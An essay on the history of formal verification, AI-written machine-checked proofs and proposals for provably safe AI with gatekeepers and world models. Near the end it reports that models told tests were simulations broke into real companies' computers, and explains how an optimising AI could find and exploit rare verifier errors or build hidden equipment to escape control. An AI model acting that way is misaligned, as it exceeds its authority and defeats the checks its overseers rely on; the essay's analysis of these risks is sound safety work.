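The influence of a bit is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in f when that bit flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and otherwise has no effect, so its influence is 0.02. If an influential bit always exists, an ordinary computer can read it, then look for the next one, and stop when the answer hardly depends on the rest. It can then imitate the quantum computer on most inputs without reading exponentially more bits.

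The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on its third day, and Lean accepted it. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition for other experts.

When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof himself. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over the proof and understood it. He had reason to be careful, since he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

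Of his two reasons, the certificate is the better evidence that no step fails. The specialists could also say which earlier ideas the proof extends and whether it answers the question people had been asking, and their exposition lets others use the method. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described a very similar retelling, but this one began after a machine had verified the proof.

People misunderstood the result despite the certificate and the exposition. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson answered that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and that it does not affect the quantum method for factoring numbers.

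The specialists had a reason to read this proof because they had worked on the problem. That supports the three critics' account of mathematics, but also their complaint about software, since nobody has the same long-standing interest in why a particular accounting package works.

### Free checking and scarce judgement

Two papers from 2026 revisit De Millo, Lipton and Perlis and draw different conclusions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that easy checking makes human judgement the bottleneck. They distinguish whether a proof is valid, which a kernel can check, from whether the formal statement means what people intended. A machine could compare the statement with the intention only if someone first wrote the intention down formally, and then someone would have to judge whether that second version matched the intention.

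They credit this argument to Fetzer, but he was writing about physical machines. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis anticipated the argument more closely with their "fundamental logical objection" that the step from requirement to specification has to be informal.

Kallel and El Louadi compare two announcements by OpenAI. In May its model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and on the same day five mathematicians published a version of the disproof that they had checked and digested. In August the company published ten results with Lean proofs. One was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and certain algebras built from them. People were still disputing the counterexample four weeks later.

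The statements of the ten results were short enough to read, at 55.6 kilobytes compared with 20.6 megabytes for the Lean proofs. The statement of the Connes result had 223 lines. Checking the statements was harder because their files contained 218 definitions of their own, 22 of them for Connes, instead of relying on Mathlib's. Someone had to compare each definition with the standard meaning, and few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to do that. OpenAI's own records listed the review as "agent-reviewed".

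The Connes dispute supports Kallel and El Louadi's argument less well than they think. A critic had claimed that the groups in the counterexample failed a condition the conjecture requires. By Kallel and El Louadi's own account, the formal statement includes that condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the accepted proof already shows that the groups satisfy it, unless the checkers are faulty. They also treat as open whether certain lemmas apply to the construction used, but the kernel checks this as part of checking the proof. An expert still had to examine the other definitions. One of them, for instance, considers only representations of a certain logical size, and the expert would have to decide whether that restriction matters.

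Fukui puts more weight on a case from 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. He said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

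*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled under Lean 4.33.1. That version had the fault Trail of Bits had found, so successful compilation alone would not have been enough to verify the proof. But the proof checkers nanoda and con-leche also accepted an exported copy, which contained no program code that could interfere with them.

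Before the Riemann proof, Kallel and El Louadi wrote that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that "unread proofs confer no belief". The proof is a clear counterexample, since experts believed it before anyone had written out the argument for human readers. They could believe it because other people had already judged the statement.

| Result | Who wrote the definitions in the statement | What followed |
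|---|---|---|
| Connes counterexample | OpenAI, for this release: 22 definitions | In dispute after four weeks |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Mostly an AI-written library: about 5,600 crucial lines | Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked the sporadic groups |
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib's contributors, before the proof existed | Certified within a day |

Fukui concludes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would take place. Some of it moves to the statement, before anyone has a proof, and some to understanding the proof afterwards. Mathematicians began trying to understand the Riemann proof within days. By the fifth day, someone had produced a version about 150 times shorter, and three mathematicians had proposed a public project to write a proof people could read.

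Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also describes the failure of his own long paper, which claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for the error and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. Doing so forced him to state a claim his manuscript had skipped. He needed certain expressions never to take square values, but had shown only that they were not squares as polynomials. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square, when t is 0. No expert had to spend weeks finding the gap, whereas readers took eleven years to find the one in Kempe's proof.

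A good shared library can therefore ease the shortage that worries Kallel and El Louadi, because one careful judgement about a definition serves everyone who uses it later. It can also spread a bad judgement. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do "lasting damage".

Fukui accepts that his argument works best for famous problems that Mathlib can already express. Much software has requirements that are neither well known nor already formalized. Cryptographers can verify code against published standards, but a company's billing rules may have no outside readers and may change before anyone has finished judging them.

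## The predictions of both sides compared with the record

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that nobody would believe an unread proof, and machine-checked mathematics counts against that prediction. Both sides made many other predictions, and as of 2026 there is enough evidence to judge most of them.

Hardly any of the predictions had a deadline. This puts the sceptics at a disadvantage, because a single success disproves "nobody will ever do this", but waiting can never disprove "this will happen eventually". To compensate, an advocate's prediction counts here as only partly right if it has come true for just a few kinds of software.

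| Prediction | Author and date | What would count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification "will not play the same key role" as proof does in mathematics | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Proof becomes routine in software engineering | Right |
| The "basic impossibility of verifying any system large enough and flexible enough" for a real task | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | A proof of one such system | Wrong |
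| The message "will never read 'VERIFIED'" | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | A checker accepts a proof of a real program | Wrong |
| "Fully automated verifying systems are out of the question" | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Machines prove useful programs correct without help | Partly right |
| "No reason to believe that verifying a modified program is any easier" than the first time | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Repairing a proof costs much less than starting again | Wrong |
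| No reason to believe that a big verification can be "the sum of many small verifications" | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Proof effort grows only in step with the system | Partly right |
| "No reason to believe that a verification can transfer to any other program" | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Verifiers reuse a proof for another program | Wrong |
| "No community could develop" | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Verifiers build on one another's work | Wrong |
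| The severity of a failure is "directly proportional" to the designer's belief that it cannot happen | De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Nothing, unless someone can measure belief | Untestable |
| Guaranteed performance is "not even a theoretical possibility" | Fetzer, 1988 | Nothing anyone could observe | Untestable |
| "It should be possible almost to eliminate debugging" | McCarthy, 1962 | Verified programs need as much debugging as others | Partly right |
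| "Testing would be an increasingly ineffective way of removing errors" | Hoare, recalling his early view in 2009 | Tests keep much larger programs reliable | Wrong |
| The advantages of proof "will eventually outweigh the difficulties" | Hoare, 1969 | Proofs never repay the effort | Partly right |
| The research "would not find widespread practical application in industry" until after he retired | Hoare, recalling in 2009 what he expected in 1968 | Widespread use before 1999 | Right |
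| "Many contracts for programs will require computer aided formal verification" of some specifications | McCarthy, 1989 | Buyers never ask for proofs | Partly right |

The sceptics were least accurate when they called something impossible. They had good evidence that proofs were laborious and dull, and that nobody had yet verified a working system, but this only supported a prediction that verification would take a lot of work. The advocates' worst predictions were about how programmers would work, especially that proof would replace testing. Their technical ideas lasted better. For example, the seL4 team still states some of its theorems in the form Hoare introduced in 1969.

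### What "verify" and "real system" meant

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could object that these verdicts misread them. They wrote that verifications are worthless "unless they can be read, understood, and refined", and few people would read the 200,000 lines of the first seL4 proof. If verifying a system means producing a proof that people read, they may have been right that nobody would verify a large system. But they also imagined an automatic verifier whose output nobody would read, and predicted that it would reject every real program. That prediction, which used "verify" in its ordinary sense, was wrong.

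De Millo and colleagues applied their prediction to any system flexible enough for a real-world task. They gave compilers and operating systems as examples of software whose specifications "fill volumes". Researchers have since verified a compiler, CompCert, and an operating-system kernel, seL4. The kernel is far smaller than a full operating system, but the verified software on Line 14 in Paris was large enough to drive trains. The "real systems" De Millo and colleagues described were mostly business software, such as billing, ticketing, payroll and a Cobol program that prints cheques. A prediction limited to such programs would have done much better, since none of the three verified systems is business software.

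Another of their examples holds up better. Users of SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals, judged it by whether it succeeded. The three doubted that anyone could turn this standard into something a verifier could use. A verifier might prove that such a program never crashes, but not that it does chemistry well.

Whether Fetzer was right depends on what "guarantee" means. If a guarantee has to be certain, he was right, but his claim is then a philosophical thesis rather than a forecast, because no improvement in computers or proofs could count against it. The Titanic effect is also untestable, because nobody has a way to measure a designer's confidence. A weaker version, that designers who trust proofs will drop their safeguards, is testable, and two prominent cases count against it. The seL4 team still tests its kernel, and Framatome still checks its generated reactor code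 with a separate program.

### How much a machine can do alone

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis called automatic verifiers "out of the question", and this prediction is the hardest to judge. Model checkers have long verified finite designs without human guidance, which refutes the prediction for simple properties. For the full correctness of large programs, it held for decades, because people had to supply the invariants and guide the difficult proofs. Even the AI systems that now write long proofs usually start from a statement that people have chosen.

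Hoare admitted in 2009 that progress in automation had surprised him too. Since 1969, the memory, speed and affordability of computers had each improved roughly a thousandfold, and he thought the algorithms for finding proofs and counterexamples had become at least a thousand times more efficient. He multiplied the four figures to get a trillionfold improvement. He called the calculation crude, and it is, because a thousand times more memory does not make a verifier a thousand times better at finding proofs. But the tools had improved enough that, he thought, researchers now found it easier to use them than to do without them.

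### What it costs to change a verified program

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason why verifying a program again after a change should be easier than verifying it the first time. That was a fair description of the evidence in 1979, since nobody had maintained the proof of a large program. The seL4 team has done so since July 2009. A computer rechecks the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that need repair. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives examples of how much work the repairs took.

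| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines several existing ones | A day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

In all three cases, repairing the proof took longer than changing the kernel, so the sceptics were right that change would be a burden. But even the work on interrupts and memory, which enlarged the kernel's design by more than a third, took only about a third as much effort as the team had already spent on proof.

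A smaller change required more proof work for its size. The team added reply capabilities, a faster way for one program to answer another's request. This affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but the proof took about a person-year to repair, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). That was about 17 per cent of the original proof effort. The repair took so much work because the change broke invariants that much of the old proof relied on. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a similar problem with CertiGC, a verified program for reclaiming unused memory. When its developers allowed programs to modify existing data, the old invariant no longer held, and they used AI to help repair the proofs.

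Invariants also explain why a proof can grow faster than the system it covers. Suppose a kernel has 10 operations and 10 invariants. Verifiers must show that each operation preserves each invariant, which makes 100 cases. If a new feature adds 10 more of each, there are 400 cases. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Doubling the statement's length would then make the proof four times as long, which is a serious obstacle to verifying much larger systems.

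The seL4 team limits this work by proving properties about an abstract description of the kernel and then showing that the C code follows that description. Optimising the C code usually doesn't change the abstract description, so the proofs about it still hold. Proving that programs cannot modify data without permission took only 7.4 person-months this way. The team estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

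The arrangement worked less well for confidentiality. The abstract description originally let the kernel run any program that was ready. A kernel that based its choice on a secret would have satisfied this description while leaking the secret. The team had to remove such free choices and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months.

Gerwin Klein (2015), a leader of the verification work, told the project's mailing list that keeping the proofs up to date was "significant work", but that the team could sustain it. He added that predicting how much work a change would take was "a bit of a black art". *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) reports that by 2021 the proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to a million and covered three processor architectures instead of one. It still describes this level of assurance as "not cheap".

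### Proofs that run again by themselves

Amazon found a less laborious way to keep proofs current for s2n, its software for encrypting internet connections. The company Galois wrote proofs that a computer reruns whenever a programmer changes the code. *Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, explains that the proofs need careful initial design but can often run again without human work. Between November 2016 and early 2018, the proofs ran 956 times, and people had to update them only three times.

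Many of those runs followed changes to code that the proofs did not cover, so the figures somewhat overstate how durable the proofs were. Galois also accepted a weaker result in exchange for automation. The code that authenticates messages has to handle many message lengths, but the routine proofs covered only some of them. Each proof covers every possible message of the chosen length, which makes it much stronger than a test of a few messages.

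The sceptics were especially worried about programs that differ by a single line. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is a good test of this worry because it describes proofs about the exact machine code of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Adding one line can move the rest of the program to new addresses, which affects every proof that refers to an address. AI agents updated the proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6. In the 25 cases with a complete record, the median update took 35 minutes and two prompts from a person. The longest took 12.2 hours because the programmers had also added a check that changed the specification. Together, the 25 updates took only 1.8 per cent of the agents' time on the project.

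The xv6 figures do not show how long the agents would have needed without the old proofs. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on whether old proofs help. AI agents had to prove updated Python components correct and compatible with the old versions. They succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proof available and in 10 of 24 without it. The whole difference came from one component, where the agents succeeded in all four trials with the old proof and never without it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that old proofs help in general, but it shows that one can make a large difference to a particular update.

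Developers can also prepare for changes they expect. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker that runs inside an operating system's kernel and needs new rules from time to time. Its developers keep the rules in a table, and proved that the checker is sound as long as each entry is. When they extended the table, they had to prove the new entries sound, but the proof connecting the checker's code to its specification needed only two one-line edits. Rechecking everything took 4.7 minutes. This works only for the kind of change the designers foresaw. Reply capabilities, by contrast, took a lot of work to add to seL4 because they broke assumptions throughout its proof.

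### Borrowing other people's proofs

De Millo and colleagues wrote that a verifier would read someone else's proof only if he could "use or borrow or swipe something from it". They thought this would never happen, because no verification had any necessary connection to another. Such borrowing later became common. According to *QED at Large*, researchers used CompCert's formal definition of C to build tools for proving other C programs correct. The developers of CertiGC then used one of those tools, the Verified Software Toolchain.

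Verifiers have also reused part of one program's proof for another program. As part of their work on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, researchers had proved that HMAC, a standard method of detecting altered messages, is secure under certain assumptions. Galois reused portions of that proof for Amazon's s2n, but it still had to prove that the s2n code followed the standard, because that part depended on the code.

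Proofs of seL4 have also carried over to new hardware. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has completed the correctness and security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. Adapting the proofs to a new circuit board with a familiar type of processor takes a few days to a few weeks. A new type of processor takes much more work because it may manage memory differently.

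The communities that grew up around these projects differ from the mathematical community the three admired. Their members mostly share definitions, tools and theorems, and seldom need to read a finished proof line by line. But the three themselves said that a verifier might look at another's work to borrow from it, so their claim that "no community could develop" was wrong even by their own account.

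### Testing and contracts

Hoare wrote in 2009 that he had been "spectacularly wrong" about testing. He had expected tests to become less useful as programs grew. He had overlooked that testing drives careless programmers out of the profession, and that a high count of failures helps the rest resist managers who want to release a program too early. He now thought his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing, since each provides evidence that the other lacks. This went further than his 1996 concession, when he told programmers to keep testing.

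Before the seL4 team began to prove that the kernel's C code matched its design, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 faults in the code. The proof uncovered 144 more. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure. Student projects are not a systematic programme of tests, so the figures exaggerate the advantage of proof over testing. But they are the kind of evidence that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had asked for in 1979, and they count against the view that there was little to gain from verification.

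They also support part of McCarthy's prediction about debugging. Klein wrote in 2015 that programmers no longer had to correct implementation faults in the verified code, which is normally a common reason for changing a program. The team had to find and remove those faults during the proof, much as McCarthy had expected. But his prediction was about programming in general, and most programmers still debug by running their programs.

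McCarthy's prediction about contracts was safer, because "the day will come" has no deadline and he asked only for proofs of "at least some of the specifications". When he wrote this, the Orange Book already required formal verification of the design for its highest rating. Later buyers could ask for the top level of the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating computer security. Klein and colleagues point out that even this level did not require a formal link between the design and the code. So some buyers ask for proofs, but there is little sign that many contracts require them.

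Hoare had also expected a fatal accident, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, to persuade software companies to try verification, but he wrote that "this never happened". When the first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996, managers responded with more tests, which was reasonable because a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error. The Pentium recall did encourage chip makers to use verification. In Hoare's view, hackers finally interested the software industry in verification, because they exploit faults that no reasonable set of tests would reach.

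### How little software has a proof

Hoare was right that verification would not spread through industry before he retired in 1999, and it has not become normal practice since. Klein's *Proof Engineering* (2016) lists verified compilers, kernels, file systems and cryptographic code, but describes the field as "still far from mainstream". Such projects often took several person-years or even decades of work. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* says that large commercial projects rarely use formal verification, although Amazon is one of its most prominent users.

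There is no reliable figure for the share of the world's software that has a proof. The proved parts of CompCert and seL4, as first published, and the software for Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle add up to about 260,000 lines, whereas telephone exchanges were running tens of millions of lines by 1996. At one recent count, seL4's proofs covered only 18 of 32 configurations.

Counting verified lines understates the influence of proofs, because developers tend to verify small pieces of code that many people depend on. For example, Dodds and colleagues report that s2n secures traffic for hundreds of millions of people.

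## What carries over to claims of provably safe AI, 2023 to 2026

Developers designed most of today's verified programs with a proof in mind, and kept them small. Since 2023, some AI researchers have proposed mathematical guarantees for AI systems that are far larger and act in the world with little supervision. Much of the old dispute applies to these proposals, but they also have some new difficulties and some new advantages.

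### What the proposals promise

In the boldest proposal, *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described mathematical proof as the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any task). They argued that however intelligent a machine becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

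Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only programs with such proofs. They would build it into AI chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines, so that a terrorist who used AI to design a virus would be blocked at every stage. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and proofs. People would need to understand the specifications and a proof checker of a few hundred lines, but not the proofs.

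They also argued that nothing weaker than proof is enough. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reasoned, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI might find it. This holds for a digital machine that the axioms describe completely. For a physical device, the proof may be missing only because nobody wrote down a fact that makes the device safe. A proof also covers only the situations that its axioms allow. If the axioms for the Thule radar had said that only missiles, aircraft and satellites return strong echoes, the proof would not have applied when the moon was in the sky.

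A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a more cautious proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a family of methods, each with three parts, and ranked the ways of building each part by how much safety they would give.

| Part | Its job | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
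| World model | Describe mathematically how the AI system affects the world | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | No model needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Define which effects are acceptable | No specification | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

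The highest level for the verifier is the kind of proof that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis admired. But Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that the level below is enough for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker. McCarthy had given much the same answer.

The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model." Fetzer would have called it a relative verification, since it depends on premises about the physical world. Instead of proving that harm is impossible, the guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even give an estimate of that limit that would become accurate with unlimited computing time.

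### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme, which planned in early 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each proposed action before it takes effect.

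In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have chosen no winner, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities soon. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she wrote that the agency had moved the £18 million set aside for training into tools for modelling and proof. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

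ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now aims to let large groups of AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs. It is starting with cybersecurity, and its web page lists eight projects in that area that share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also invited bids from teams that would attack verified systems to look for weaknesses. The programme ends in 2027.

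ARIA has therefore moved from proving what an AI system will do in the world towards using AI to verify software, which is closer to the kind of work that succeeded with seL4 and CompCert. It made the change because AI was progressing quickly and the prospects for agreement were poor, not because anyone had refuted the original plan. ARIA still hopes to reach energy grids and clinical trials.

### Dickson and Omohundro

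The fullest criticism of the proposals, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, August 2024), argued that they would not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Dickson's first objection was Fetzer's, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 per cent of the risk to programming. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failures from about 50 missions in 100 to about 40. Most of the failures would remain, but preventing one in five would still be a large benefit from a single method.

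Dickson's next two objections were about biology. He argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also argued that simulating a body would require accurate data about its initial state. Google researchers had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

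Dickson then argued that AI would not remove these obstacles soon enough, because an AGI would be roughly as capable as a human expert, and experts had already spent millions of hours on the same problems. He underestimated what a very large number of fast experts might do, but he was right that better theorem provers do not supply missing measurements.

Finally, he asked how a buyer could know that a proof about a DNA synthesiser described the machine in front of him, which might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on. This was a practical problem with VIPER, whose manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents from the ones Cohn verified. Ammann now lists the same question among the programme's open problems.

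Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He replied that formal methods were rare because people had seldom needed them badly enough, and that both the danger and the tools were about to change. He reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026. He also argued that engineers would not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they could design new ones to be verifiable. The history of seL4 and CompCert supports his point about design, and in 2026 AI systems went well beyond the experts' forecast.

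Omohundro's answer about physics was weaker. He argued that complete formal models are possible in principle because the known laws already cover everything in ordinary human experience. But he and his co-authors had noted in the 2024 paper that even perfect physical laws would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws.

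When another reader asked whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused more narrowly on software, cryptography and hardware that an AI could not break into. The reader answered that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed this was potentially a huge problem, and said his eventual design required all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

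### Who cites the earlier dispute

Tegmark and Omohundro did not list De Millo, Lipton and Perlis or Fetzer in their references, and neither did Dickson. Ammann's reading list includes papers on CompCert and seL4, but nothing from the controversy. These lists don't show everything the writers knew. But Dickson was puzzled that leading researchers had mostly dismissed limitations that engineers had understood "for decades", and he could have cited a long debate in print about those limitations.

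Recent authors who do return to the dispute mostly write about mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi use it to discuss when people should accept proofs written by AI, as does Fukui. The 1979 paper is also the first reference in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which has a subtitle describing automated proof-solving as "the Same Old Dead End".

### Old arguments that still apply

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out that no proof can cover the step from what people want to what they write down. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that people must take this step, but they underestimate its difficulty even in their simplest case. They call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a computer that let him in would still meet the specification.

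Dalrymple and colleagues are more candid about the difficulty. They suggest that AI could criticise specifications and find cases where two versions differ. This could improve on earlier tools, since an AI system might well have flagged the moon, which the radar's designers overlooked. Somebody would still have to decide whether each suggestion matched what people wanted.

Brian Cantwell Smith's objection that a model may not fit the world applies directly to the world models in proposals for provably safe AI. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He develops a widely used software testing tool and supports verification as one method among several.

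Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, that is 99 per cent for 100 steps, but only 37 per cent for 10,000 steps. The formula is correct, but somebody has to estimate ε, and the designers at Thule could not have usefully estimated the chance that they had failed to account for the moon.

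Their second reply is that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, people should be able to build an accurate model of the world. This does not follow, because an attacker can succeed with much less knowledge than a verifier needs. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, but proving that a house is secure requires knowing about every way in.

The third reply is the strongest. Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, but writing them down in a world model lets people examine them and lets the system monitor for signs that they are failing. Some assumptions still fail before anyone thinks to check them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had connected tests to the internet, so models that had been told the tests were simulations broke into real companies' computers.

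A proof can show only that a violation of the specification contradicts a description of the system, though a buyer may take it to cover the system itself. Charter's advertisements for VIPER claimed a proof about "the chip", and Tegmark and Omohundro similarly overreach when they write that it would be "provably physically impossible" for a system to violate its contract. Dalrymple and colleagues say what their guarantees are relative to, but the name "guaranteed safe" omits that qualification. Their definition also admits a method whose estimate becomes accurate only after unlimited computing time. They do say that strong guarantees need one of the top three levels of verifier, so a buyer would have to ask which level the seller had used.

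The sceptics of 1979 mistook the difficulty of verifying large systems for impossibility. Dickson mostly avoids this mistake by limiting his claims to the near term. But he also argues that if proofs about physical devices were remotely practical, several examples would already come to mind. Someone could have made the same argument about verified compilers in 1979.

Impossibility theorems need similar care. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that an AI system cannot satisfy strict definitions of safety, trust and general intelligence all at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. The result does not rule out a gatekeeper that only has to keep trains apart, because that gatekeeper needs to meet neither definition.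 Similarly, Meyer's theorem about a universe-sized computer did not rule out proofs of ordinary programs.

Some defenders have also narrowed their claims. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* offers a single near-term use of guaranteed safe AI as an answer to people who dismiss the whole idea, and does not try to show that the approach solves AI safety in general.

Advocates have repeated their predecessors' mistake about how quickly practice would change. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro offered a hopeful scenario for 2025, not a forecast, in which a freely available model generates verified replacements for existing code and "The world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear." But in May 2026, Ammann wrote that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace with AI's ability to write it.

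### What is new

Hoare knew why each of the five lines in his division program was there. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Nobody chose them individually, and nobody can supply an invariant for them. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model far too large for useful verification. Verifiers could simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact. A similar simplification caused binary search to fail, and Hatfield-Dodds says this one would make the verifiers' conclusions irrelevant to the real model.

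Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking what the AI system produces instead of its weights. CompCert checks its register assignments this way. A neural network could propose a railway timetable by a method nobody understands, and a verified program could confirm that no two trains would ever occupy the same section of track at the same time. This works well if people can say exactly what makes an output acceptable, which is much harder for medical advice.

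Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposed extracting what a neural network has learned into conventional programs, verifying those programs, and using them instead of the network. He conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of their knowledge as code, and observed that people can write some of their knowledge as programs, whereas cats cannot. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs will match neural networks at the tasks networks do best. If Hatfield-Dodds is right, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and the proofs will not cover those networks. He also notes that someone could turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answers.

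What has to be specified has also changed. CompCert's theorem relates one program to another, but a safety specification for AI may have to rule out harm to people anywhere. McCarthy's distinction between what a program outputs and what it brings about, and Barwise's between a correct program and a correct system, apply on a much larger scale.

A programmer who replied to Omohundro compared two safety requirements. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that the program never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's database, perhaps through a series of requests that all look innocent, would require knowing every fault in every database the program might contact. A program that contacted nothing would be safe but useless. The programmer thought the same problem would be much harder in biology, where nobody has the source code.

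AI systems also search for the best plan, which makes rare errors in a model much more dangerous. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan for every million plans it checks. An AI system that picks an approved plan at random will almost certainly pick a safe one. But if it examines 100 million plans, it will find about 100 that the verifier wrongly approved. It may then choose one of these, because a plan that does harm the model leaves out can easily score higher than a safe plan. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Hoare's advice to leave very rare bugs alone fails when a system's search can find and exploit them.

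The threat of attack also strengthens the case for proof, because a proof covers every attack that its model allows. A defender with a proof can concentrate on the model, the specification and the physical machine.

Proofs have become much easier to produce. AI systems now write proofs of millions of lines, work that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted anyone would do. In 2025 Tegmark reported that AI systems given a specification could write both a program and its proof 82 per cent of the time with Dafny, a language built for verification, 44 per cent with Rust and 27 per cent with Lean. When people supplied the program and the AI system only had to write the proof, success rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

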